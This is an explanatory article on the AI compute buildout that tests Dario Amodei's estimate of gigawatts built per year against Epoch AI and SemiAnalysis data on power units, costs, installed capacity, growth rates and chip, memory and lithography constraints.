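# The AI compute buildout: how many gigawatts are being added, what a gigawatt costs per year, and what the total comes to

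## The estimate and the units it uses

The AI compute buildout is the construction of data centres to train and run AI models. The companies behind it measure their capacity in gigawatts, or billions of watts of electrical power. One gigawatt is about as much power as a million American homes use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

On 13 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that the industry was building perhaps 10–15 gigawatts that year. He said the figure goes up roughly threefold a year, which he took to mean 30–40 gigawatts in 2027, perhaps 100 in 2028 and perhaps 300 in 2029. Each gigawatt costs on the order of $10–15 billion a year, he said, so the industry's total would reach "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". He said he was doing the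 arithmetic in his head, and his figures are rounded. A strict tripling of 10–15 gigawatts gives 30–45 in 2027, 90–135 in 2028 and 270–405 in 2029.

Amodei gave the gigawatt estimate when Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying more computing capacity. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reported his main answer for Fortune the next day. Amodei thought that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre could arrive within one to two years, but he did not know how long the revenue would take to follow, and a company that bought too much and was wrong by a single year could go bankrupt. The estimate was part of his second answer, that the industry as a whole was already heading for the sums Patel thought such a technology would justify, whatever Anthropic did.

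Amodei did not say at what point in the data centre he was measuring the gigawatts, or whether he was counting capacity in operation or newly added. He also did not say whether the $10–15 billion was an owner's cost or a tenant's.

### What a data centre contains, and why its size is in watts

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers in tall metal cabinets called racks. One standard rack from the chip company Nvidia, the NVL72, is a little over two metres tall and holds 72 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation). It draws more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws 10, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips. The coolant passes the heat to water, and large chillers or evaporative towers outside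 the building get rid of it. The site also needs a substation to connect it to the grid and backup generators, usually diesel. Some sites run their own natural gas turbines.

Floor area is a poor measure of an AI data centre's size, because the same row of racks can hold ten times as much hardware, measured by power, as it would in an ordinary data centre. Chip counts are also a poor measure, because they treat old and new chips as equal. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, said in August 2026 that the chips then being installed delivered three to five times the performance per watt of the previous generation (interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*). Epoch AI's *Methodology* accounts for this difference by converting each site's capacity to H100-equivalents. It divides the site's peak 8-bit operations per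 second by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the peak of one Nvidia H100.

That is the better unit for comparing computing power, but it is less useful to someone planning a site, who has to find the electricity first. The economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) argues in *Financing the AI Buildout* that access to reliable power, transmission and suitable land now matters as much to the expansion of AI as advances in models and chips.

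Measuring in watts also makes costs easier to estimate. Epoch AI finds that the price of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat over time, even though each watt does more computing. A single figure in dollars per gigawatt can therefore serve for several generations of hardware, and Amodei's calculation depends on this when it uses the same $10–15 billion figure from 2026 through 2029. But gigawatts understate the growth in computing. If efficiency keeps improving, 300 gigawatts in 2029 would do far more than twenty or thirty times the computing of 10–15 gigawatts in 2026.

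### IT power, facility power and PUE

Only part of the electricity that enters a data centre reaches the computers. IT power is what the servers and network equipment can draw at full load. Facility power is IT power plus cooling, losses in power conversion, lighting and other overhead. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power, so a site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.

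A site that can draw one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) and has a PUE of 1.4 has 1,000 ÷ 1.4, or about 714 megawatts, of IT power. The other 286 megawatts go to overhead. Switches and management machines use some of the IT power, leaving about 627 megawatts for the AI servers. Ordinary processors and other parts inside those servers use another share, leaving about 410 megawatts for the GPUs. These ratios come from Epoch AI, which derived them largely from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. Multiplying them (1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4) gives 2.44 watts of facility power for every watt of GPU power.

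The last ratio, facility power to IT power, varies most with the owner. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes 1.4 for most sites but 1.2 for those of hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Google and Amazon). At 1.2, the same 1,000 megawatts would support 833 megawatts of IT equipment. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database total 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power, a ratio of 1.3.

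The Uptime Institute's *Capacity allocation and the next generation of AI-era KPIs* (2026) describes PUE as the industry's primary benchmark of infrastructure efficiency. Published PUEs usually compare energy used over a period, typically a year. Google averaged 1.09 on that basis in 2025. Sizing a substation requires the PUE at full load, which Epoch AI calls peak PUE. Epoch AI expects this to be slightly higher than the average because more cooling is needed on hot summer days.

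The cost per gigawatt also depends on which power is counted. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Its methodology now gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and typically $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. All IT equipment together uses 1.14 times as much power as the servers alone, so $44 billion per gigawatt of server power is equivalent to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Nearly all of the apparent fall from $44 billion to $38 billion therefore comes from the change of unit. It is also unclear which kind of power Amodei's series counts. If he meant facility power, his 300 gigawatts would support only 214–250 gigawatts of IT equipment.

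### Power and energy

As Cook explains in *How much is a gigawatt?*, a gigawatt is a rate of energy use, and the total energy used is that rate multiplied by time. A site that draws one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours. Seattle uses about 9 terawatt-hours a year, which is why people compare a one-gigawatt site to that city.

Epoch AI estimates that idle time and maintenance reduce a site's average draw to 60–80% of its capacity, so a gigawatt of capacity uses roughly 5.3–7 terawatt-hours a year.

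Here, "cost per gigawatt-year" means the cost of having one gigawatt of equipment available for a year, whether busy or idle. In physics, a gigawatt-year is an amount of energy, equal to 8.76 terawatt-hours, but electricity is only a small part of the cost. Epoch AI models a site with one gigawatt of IT power, 71% utilisation, a PUE of 1.14 and an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity for that site would cost roughly $0.6 billion a year, out of a total of $8.5 billion.

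### Capacity running, capacity added, capacity promised

The installed base is all the capacity that exists at a given date, while annual additions are the capacity the industry adds during a year. People state both in plain gigawatts. Dylan Patel used both measures in the August interview. He put OpenAI's installed base at 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and Anthropic's at less, and expected both to finish the year above 5. He also forecast worldwide additions of 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and about 70 in 2028. SemiAnalysis usually forecasts annual additions, and *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) defends a figure of "+43GW" for 2027, where the plus sign indicates added capacity.

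A company may also announce gigawatts that are not yet running. The Energy Mag reported that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had 1.5 gigawatts of active power in the second quarter of 2026 and about 3.7 gigawatts under contract. Anthropic announced an agreement with Amazon for "up to 5 gigawatts", of which it expected nearly one by the end of 2026. Quoting the larger number as present capacity would overstate CoreWeave's capacity more than twofold and that of the Amazon agreement about fivefold.

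### Capital cost, yearly cost and rent

Some cost estimates give the capital cost, which is spent once to build and equip a site, while others give a cost per year. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the capital cost of a one-gigawatt campus at about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for IT equipment. Multiplying the capital cost by a capital recovery factor gives a yearly cost. The factor is the share that must be recovered each year to repay the capital cost with interest over the equipment's life. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and network equipment, so $100 of servers costs $24 a year, and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. It then adds operating costs to get $8.5 billion per gigawatt-year.

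A tenant instead pays a rental price, which normally has to cover the owner's yearly cost and leave a profit. The industry quotes this price per megawatt, and $10 million per megawatt equals $10 billion per gigawatt. Dylan Patel's figures for the base cost of compute in August 2026 were $10, $13 or $15 million per megawatt, which match Amodei's range of $10–15 billion per gigawatt almost exactly. Amodei's range is probably a rental price, since Anthropic rents much of its capacity from larger companies.

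It is easy to confuse the capital cost of a gigawatt with its yearly rent. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, from early 2026, the host divided the $600 billion of capital spending forecast for Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft that year by the yearly rent of a gigawatt. He got close to 50 gigawatts, far more than anyone expected to see switched on. Dylan Patel replied, fairly, that much of the money was for later years, such as deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. But the division also used the wrong cost, because dividing by a yearly rent gives the capacity that $600 billion would hire for one year. At Epoch AI's capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, the money would build about 16 gigawatts of IT power.

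Contract totals add another complication because they cover several years. Amodei pointed out in February that buying $1 trillion of compute a year really means committing to $5 trillion, since the contracts run for five years. Patel then suggested that Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029, and Amodei answered that the industry would reach multiple trillions a year. He said this was exactly what Patel had predicted, but a total can't be compared with a yearly rate without knowing how many years the total covers.

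### Two readings of the series, and two formulas

Amodei's figures of 10–15, 30–40, 100 and 300 gigawatts could be the total capacity running in each year. He gave their cost per year, which favours this reading because a yearly cost applies to all capacity in operation, old and new. Patel read the figures this way in his next question, when he supposed that Anthropic would have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, multiplied that by $10 billion and got $100 billion a year. Amodei objected that the numbers were too small but did not dispute the method.

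The figures could equally be the capacity added in each year, since Amodei referred to "the amount of compute the industry is building this year".

The growth rate doesn't show which reading is right, because if the installed base triples every year, the additions triple too. On the second reading, 300 gigawatts added in 2029 would imply about 450 in existence by the end of that year, since two-thirds of the capacity would be new. On the first, the total would be 300. The wording supports one reading and the price supports the other, and someone multiplying in his head may not have had either firmly in mind. Both lead to trillions of dollars a year by 2029.

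Two formulas keep the quantities apart:

*Yearly bill (dollars per year) = capacity running (gigawatts) × cost per gigawatt-year (dollars per gigawatt per year)*

*Yearly investment (dollars per year) = capacity added (gigawatts per year) × capital cost (dollars per gigawatt)*

The yearly bill and the yearly investment are both in dollars per year, which is why people confuse them, but they measure different payments. The bill is what users pay for the capacity, or what it costs owners who use it themselves. The investment is what builders spend, and they recover it from later years' bills, so adding the two would count the same equipment twice. In each formula, both terms on the right have to use the same kind of gigawatt, either IT or facility.

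Capacity running should be an average over the year. A fleet that grows evenly from 100 gigawatts in January to 300 in December averages 200, so someone has to pay for 200 gigawatt-years. On the first reading, Amodei's series goes into the top formula directly, or after averaging if his figures are for the end of each year. On the second, it goes into the bottom formula, and the top formula needs a running total of the additions plus the capacity the industry already had at the end of 2025.

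## Counting installed capacity and measuring its growth

Nobody meters the world's AI data centres as a group. Owners disclose only some of their sites, and companies that rent capacity seldom say how much they use. Outsiders have to estimate installed capacity, either from the chips that manufacturers have sold or from the buildings that house them. The research institute Epoch AI uses both methods.

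### From chip sales to gigawatts

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers sold through the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts of facility power, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It multiplies the number of chips by each chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to account for everything else in the building.

The number of chips is hard to establish because manufacturers rarely publish it. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the revenue the company reported from AI computing hardware, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It splits that revenue among chip models using what Nvidia tells investors about the mix, then divides each share by an estimated average price ($25,000–32,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024). For Google's chips, called TPUs, it uses the revenue of Broadcom, the chip designer that supplies them, and an estimate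 of what they cost to make. For Amazon, it relies mainly on one chip volume the company disclosed, and for Huawei, on outside analysts.

The largest of these estimates can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total is within 3% of Huang's, but its Blackwell count is about 15% lower, which matters a little because the newer chips draw more power. The estimates for other manufacturers are less certain. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end of most of its 90% intervals is about twice the lower end, and its Amazon figures are the weakest.

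Rated power, or thermal design power, is roughly the most electricity a chip can draw continuously. Epoch AI lists 791,332 H100s and H200s sold in the third quarter of 2024, each rated at 700 watts. Together, their rated power is 554 megawatts. Multiplying by 2.5 gives 1.4 gigawatts of facility power.

The quarterly table, which begins in 2022, adds up to 1.0 gigawatt of chip power sold by September 2023 and 4.1 gigawatts by September 2024. The total at the end of 2025 must be about 12 gigawatts, which is 30 gigawatts of facility power divided by 2.5. That fits with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which put the chips alone at over 10 gigawatts. In facility power, the three totals are about 2.5, 10 and 30 gigawatts.

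The multiplier of 2.5, which comes from a data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, is probably a little high. With the peak PUEs that Epoch AI assumes for individual sites, the multiplier is 2.1 for hyperscalers and 2.4 for others, so 12 gigawatts of chips would need 25–29 gigawatts of facility power. The lower multiplier applies to much of the stock, because Google and Meta alone own about a third of the world's AI computing capacity. Elsewhere Epoch AI describes total draw as "roughly twice" the chips' rated power, which would be 24 gigawatts.

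Other omissions matter less. The count leaves out small manufacturers such as Cerebras and Groq and all chips sold before 2022, and it doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. These errors partly offset one another, and sales have grown so fast that old chips are a small part of the total. The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is partly an extrapolation.

### Chips sold and chips running

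Chips can take months to start running after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If deployment takes one quarter, about 16 million were running at that date, which is the total sold by the end of September. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were running.

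There is little evidence on the lag. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it was down to weeks. But the full lag can be longer than the installation time, because Nvidia may book a sale before the data centre's owner takes delivery, for example when it sells to a server assembler.

Applying the same proportions to the 30 gigawatts gives 24 gigawatts running at the end of 2025 with the short lag and 18 with the long one. Both figures are slightly too low, because the chips still waiting for installation are the newest, and those do more computing per watt. In a separate estimate that falls between the two, the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, expected AI data centres to reach about 21 gigawatts of total power capacity in 2025 (*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025).

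All of these totals are above the 10–15 gigawatts that Amodei gave for 2026, so his series can't measure the world's installed base. It is closer to annual additions. Manufacturers sold about 20 gigawatts' worth of chips, measured in facility power, in the fifteen months to December 2025. That is 16 gigawatts a year, or about 11 in IT power. If Amodei meant additions, his starting figure for 2026 was low, because the industry was already buying chips at about that rate in 2025.

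### Satellite images and permits

The second method starts from the buildings. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports and satellite images. It distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse by the cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, a row of backup generators, and a substation. The cooling units are the most informative, because almost all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat.

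From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how much heat a unit can remove given its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. The estimate for a site is then:

*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting.

The model's estimate can come close to one based on permit data, as it does for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, from which the model derives 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the building lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

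Estimating power from cooling equipment can also go badly wrong. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, it estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't cover them. If the number of chips is known, Epoch AI prefers to multiply it by the server power per chip. It also compares sources. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

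Its analysis suggests that an estimate of a site's IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. A site listed at 1,000 megawatts probably has between 714 and 1,400. Errors at different sites partly cancel when the sites are added together, but an error in an assumption used for all of them, such as the PUE, does not.

The main difficulty is that the database is incomplete. It began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the computing power that manufacturers had delivered. On 16 September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage at 86 sites and 44% of global AI compute. By 3 December, Epoch AI put the share at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30–79%. Small sites, especially those under 100 megawatts, are the most likely to be missing.

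If the database's 20.4 gigawatts of facility power are 46% of the world's AI capacity, the world total is about 44 gigawatts, with a range of 26 to 68 because the coverage estimate is uncertain. A total of 44 gigawatts in late 2026 is plausible given the 30 gigawatts of chips sold by the end of 2025. But the chip sales only weakly confirm the total, because Epoch AI calculates the coverage from its own chip-sales figures, and an error in those would also affect the total.

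The satellite method does add evidence about individual sites, including when each one starts up. In its 6 November ranking, Epoch AI listed Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana as the largest site, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's newer figures put Colossus 2, in Memphis, first with 1,246 megawatts.

### What is known about the labs

OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have disclosed its capacity in gigawatts over several years. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The figures cover data centres that OpenAI rents. They presumably exclude the machines Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks those machines could add about 25%.

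The usual figure for Anthropic's capacity, 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, is an estimate from an internal memo by its rival OpenAI. There is some reason to doubt it, because 1.4 gigawatts is more than 70% of OpenAI's capacity, while Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year, and Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic's spending rose towards the end. Epoch AI's own estimate is 1.19 million H100-equivalents for Anthropic, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million, against 1.74 million for OpenAI.

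Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. The quarterly figure is equivalent to about $40 billion a year, which would pay for 2.7–4 gigawatts at Amodei's $10–15 billion per gigawatt-year.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. Including xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta, the share is probably still below half. The rest goes to smaller developers, recommendation systems such as the one that orders an Instagram feed, and other kinds of AI model. The growth rate of OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore a poor guide to the industry's.

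### A check against electricity use

Thirty gigawatts of AI capacity running at full load for a year would use 263 terawatt-hours. The International Energy Agency put the consumption of all the world's data centres in 2025 at about 485 terawatt-hours, as Enlit World reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). It is hard to believe that AI used more than half of that. The research firm Gartner estimated in November 2025 that data centres would use 448 terawatt-hours that year, including 93 for servers built for AI.

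Timing explains much of the gap, because the 30 gigawatts is a year-end figure and includes chips still in transit. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, the capacity running at the start of 2025 was what manufacturers had sold by September 2024, about 10 gigawatts. By December it was about 24, so the average for the year was around 17. Average draw is 60–80% of capacity, so 17 gigawatts would use roughly 90–120 terawatt-hours over the year. A lag of two quarters lowers the range to 67–90.

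Gartner's 93 terawatt-hours falls inside the first range, but it covers only the servers. Multiplying by 1.3 to include cooling and other overhead gives about 121 terawatt-hours, just above the top of that range. The two sources may also differ in what they count as an AI server, since Epoch AI leaves out some manufacturers and all chips from before 2022.

The electricity data are therefore consistent with the installed capacity Epoch AI describes. But they aren't enough to determine whether 18 or 24 gigawatts was running at the end of 2025, because uncertainty about utilisation alone changes the estimate by a third.

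### How compute, watts and dollars are connected

Growth rates for the buildout differ partly because people measure different things. Some count computing capacity, some count power and some count money. One identity connects the three for any batch of equipment:

*compute = watts × compute per watt = dollars × compute per dollar*

The same holds for growth. If power doubles and compute per watt rises by 30%, compute grows 2.6-fold.

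By Epoch AI's prices and ratings, an Nvidia A100 draws 400 watts, costs $12,000 and has 0.315 times the computing capacity of its successor, the H100. A gigawatt of chip power therefore runs 2.5 million A100s, which cost $30 billion and amount to 0.79 million H100-equivalents. An H100 draws 700 watts and costs $25,000, so a gigawatt runs 1.43 million of them, at a cost of $35.7 billion. The H100s provide 81% more compute per watt and, because a gigawatt of them costs 19% more, 52% more compute per dollar.

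Spending and power tend to grow together, because the price per watt changes much less than performance does. Here it rose only from $30 to about $36. But the price varies between manufacturers. In the same table, Google pays about $12 per watt for its TPU v5e, and Amazon's Trainium2 costs $8. If those companies' chips gained share, the same spending would buy more gigawatts.

Growth in capital spending should be compared with growth in annual capacity additions, because installed capacity can grow at a different rate. Suppose installed capacity triples in one year, from 1 to 3, an addition of 2. If additions grow 2.5-fold the next year, to 5, installed capacity reaches 8, and its growth slows from 3-fold to 2.7-fold.

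### Growth in computing capacity

The total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, but growth in quarterly additions has slowed. Those additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived in volume just after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had created demand for it. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that they have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means they double every nine months.

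The installed base tripled in 2025, and on 18 November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it had grown 2.6-fold over the latest year. That is almost exactly the growth we would expect from the arithmetic above.

Epoch AI sees some evidence that additions are slowing further, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July. By contrast, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, while the number of chips rose by only about 65%.

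The useful output of chips can grow faster than their capacity measured in H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. This may partly explain why Dylan Patel described gains of three to five times per generation, while the gains in Epoch AI's data are much smaller.

### Growth in watts

Power has grown more slowly than compute in every case where both are known. The table gives growth per year, and the last column is the second column divided by the third.

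| | Compute | Power | Compute per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold since 2022, September 2024 to December 2025 | 3.0× | 2.4× | 1.3× |
| OpenAI, end of 2023 to end of 2025 | 4.1× | 3.1× | 1.3× |
| Largest single site, since mid-2024 | 3.3× | 2.3× | 1.4× |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | 2.5× | 2.0× | 1.3× |

The first row comes from the chip-sales data. Manufacturers had sold about 5 million H100-equivalents by September 2024 and 20 million fifteen months later, while chip power rose from 4.1 to 12 gigawatts. The multiplier of 2.5 doesn't affect the growth rate, because it applies equally to both dates. For the same reason, growth rates are generally more reliable than the totals behind them. But the 12 gigawatts is rounded, and if the true total was nearer 10, power grew only twofold a year.

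OpenAI's row is weaker evidence about efficiency than it looks, because Epoch AI derived the lab's compute largely from its disclosed power. The figure for growth in power comes directly from OpenAI.

According to Epoch AI, the highest IT power at any single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the highest computing capacity has doubled every seven months. The largest site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and the largest in late May 2026 had 760,000. These records show how fast companies can build in one place, but they don't measure the growth of the whole industry, because a few owners can concentrate their chips on fewer campuses without buying more.

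The last row covers a longer period. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled public data on more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, and Epoch AI found that the power and hardware cost of the leading ones doubled every year. Ostrovsky (2026) also says in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that data centres' power requirements are roughly doubling every year. The ITU's figure of 21 gigawatts for 2025 was more than four times the figure for 2023, equivalent to slightly more than doubling each year.

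### Growth in dollars

Hyperscalers have been increasing their capital spending by a fairly steady 70% a year, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware grew faster at first, from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $38.9 billion the next year (a 3.4-fold increase) and $102.3 billion the year after (2.6-fold). That growth has since settled at around 70% a year as well.

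AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying 1.7-fold spending growth by 1.3 gives 2.2-fold growth in new computing capacity, somewhat less than the 2.5-fold that Epoch AI measures. The two figures need not match exactly, because hyperscalers' capital spending includes land, buildings and things unrelated to AI, and other companies buy chips too.

Converting the growth in spending and in new compute to watts narrows the range for annual additions. With a flat price per watt, 1.7-fold growth in spending means 1.7-fold growth in the gigawatts added. Dividing the 2.5-fold growth in new compute by a 1.3-fold gain in compute per watt gives 1.9-fold. By either estimate, the gigawatts the industry adds have been somewhat less than doubling each year.

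### Has the industry ever tripled its gigawatts in a year?

OpenAI roughly tripled its computing capacity in both 2024 and 2025. For the industry as a whole, the best candidate for a year of such growth is the one ending in September 2024, when the total power capacity of AI chips sold since 2022 rose from 1.0 to 4.1 gigawatts.

That fourfold rise is overstated, because Epoch AI's table includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. The capacity of Nvidia and Google chips alone rose from 1.0 to 3.6 gigawatts, or 3.5-fold. Even this figure is too high, because it leaves out chips from before 2022, which lowers the starting point proportionally more than the end. Adding 0.27 gigawatts of old chips at both dates, equivalent to about 670,000 A100s, would reduce the growth to exactly threefold.

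The industry probably came close to tripling its gigawatts once, from around 3 gigawatts of facility power. Since then, power has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and the rate seems to be falling. If compute per watt is still improving 1.3-fold a year, power only doubled during the latest 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity. The threefold annual growth Amodei gives is faster than any on record for an industry of the present size. Over three years, tripling annually would multiply capacity by 27, compared with 8 for doubling.

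Amodei's figures fit the frontier labs much better. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five largest labs add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which would need about 6.7 gigawatts at OpenAI's ratio of compute to power. If that tripled during 2026, it would average about 13 gigawatts over the year, in the middle of Amodei's range. He said he was describing the industry, but he may have assumed it was growing as fast as the labs, since his own lab's compute spending grows fourfold a year.

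The labs can increase their compute faster than the industry only while they have a small share of the total. Epoch AI describes a case where the two largest labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Within five years, they use about 80% of the total. After that, they can grow no faster than the industry adds capacity. For the labs to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

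## What limits how many gigawatts can be added each year

A gigawatt of AI capacity needs chips, memory, a building, electricity and permission to build. If factories make enough chips for 50 gigawatts in a year but utilities can connect only 30, then 30 gigawatts start running and the remaining chips wait. The slowest stage sets the total:

*Annual additions = the smallest of chips made, buildings finished, power connected and projects permitted (each in gigawatts per year)*

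Owners can avoid this limit only for a few months, by using up stocks of chips or filling empty buildings. Over several years, the gigawatts they can add depend on how long each stage takes to expand.

### Wafers, memory and packaging

Factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon. In his early 2026 interview, Dylan Patel estimated that one gigawatt of IT power using Nvidia's Rubin generation takes about 55,000 wafers from the leading-edge 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from the older 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. At those rates, 30 gigawatts of Rubin systems would use 1.65 million leading-edge wafers and 5.1 million memory wafers.

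The main designers of AI chips now all want the same leading-edge wafers. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Nvidia is moving to the 3-nanometre process with Rubin, Google with its seventh TPU and Amazon with Trainium3, while AMD already uses it. Nvidia's new CPU and several networking chips also need it. When Google asked the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC for more capacity in late 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% more for 2026, according to Patel's reconstruction. A new factory takes two to three years to build.

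Memory is also in short supply. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is DRAM stacked beside the processor, and a wafer yields only a quarter to a third as many bits of it as of ordinary DRAM. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built no new factories for three or four years. They started again only after prices had risen, and since a factory takes two years to build, Patel expects little new production space before late 2027 or 2028. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the IEA also expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

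Industry analysts estimate that high-bandwidth memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027, or about 28.5 gigawatts of IT power including network equipment. That total is close to the 30 gigawatts Dylan Patel forecasts for 2026, but far below the 50 gigawatts he forecasts for 2027.

AI companies can get more memory by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. Patel projects that smartphone sales will fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027, as memory makes phones more expensive. The share of phone memory this frees is smaller than the percentage fall in sales, because the cheapest phones disappear first and they contain the least memory. A bit of high-bandwidth memory also takes up three or four times the wafer area of a bit of phone memory.

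In advanced packaging, manufacturers join the processor and its memory into one unit. Patel says packaging was the main bottleneck a couple of years ago but is much simpler to expand than wafer production. But the International Energy Agency (IEA) still listed packaging among the shortages in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, along with memory, power equipment and grid connections, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

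### From lithography machines to gigawatts

Patel expects that by 2028 or 2029 the limit will be the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on a wafer. They cost $300–400 million each, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. He says ASML can make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030.

A leading-edge wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so 55,000 wafers need about 1.1 million passes. Patel estimates that a gigawatt needs roughly 2 million passes in total, which leaves a plausible 900,000 or so for memory and older logic wafers. The memory maker SK hynix reportedly uses 4 EUV layers for one generation of DRAM and 5 for the next, according to Chen's *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*. At one pass per layer, 170,000 memory wafers need 680,000–850,000 passes, and the 6,000 older logic wafers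 add few.

One machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which comes to about 591,000 passes a year. The chips for a gigawatt need 2 million passes, or 3.4 machines running for a year, and Patel uses 3.5. These machines last for many years, so 3.5 of them can supply the chips for another gigawatt every year. The size of the fleet therefore limits annual additions, and ASML's yearly output only determines how fast that limit rises.

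Patel counts 250–300 EUV machines already in factories and estimates that ASML's output through 2030 will bring the total to about 700. Those machines could make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else, but they will also make chips for phones and PCs, so the real limit is lower.

EUV machines aren't the main constraint yet. By the same arithmetic, adding 30 gigawatts a year takes 105 machines, well under half of those that exist. Patel thinks the tighter constraint on chipmakers in 2026 and 2027 is the shortage of clean rooms to put machines in.

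Amodei's figure for 2029 looks very difficult to reach on these numbers. If ASML's output rises evenly, factories will have about 580–630 EUV machines at the end of that year, enough to add 165–180 gigawatts of IT power annually. Adding 300 gigawatts would take 1,050 machines. If Amodei meant capacity in operation, growing from 100 to 300 gigawatts would still take 700. There would be enough machines only if he also meant facility power. At a PUE of 1.3, 200 gigawatts of facility power include 154 gigawatts of IT power, which would need about 540 machines, or nearly every one in the world.

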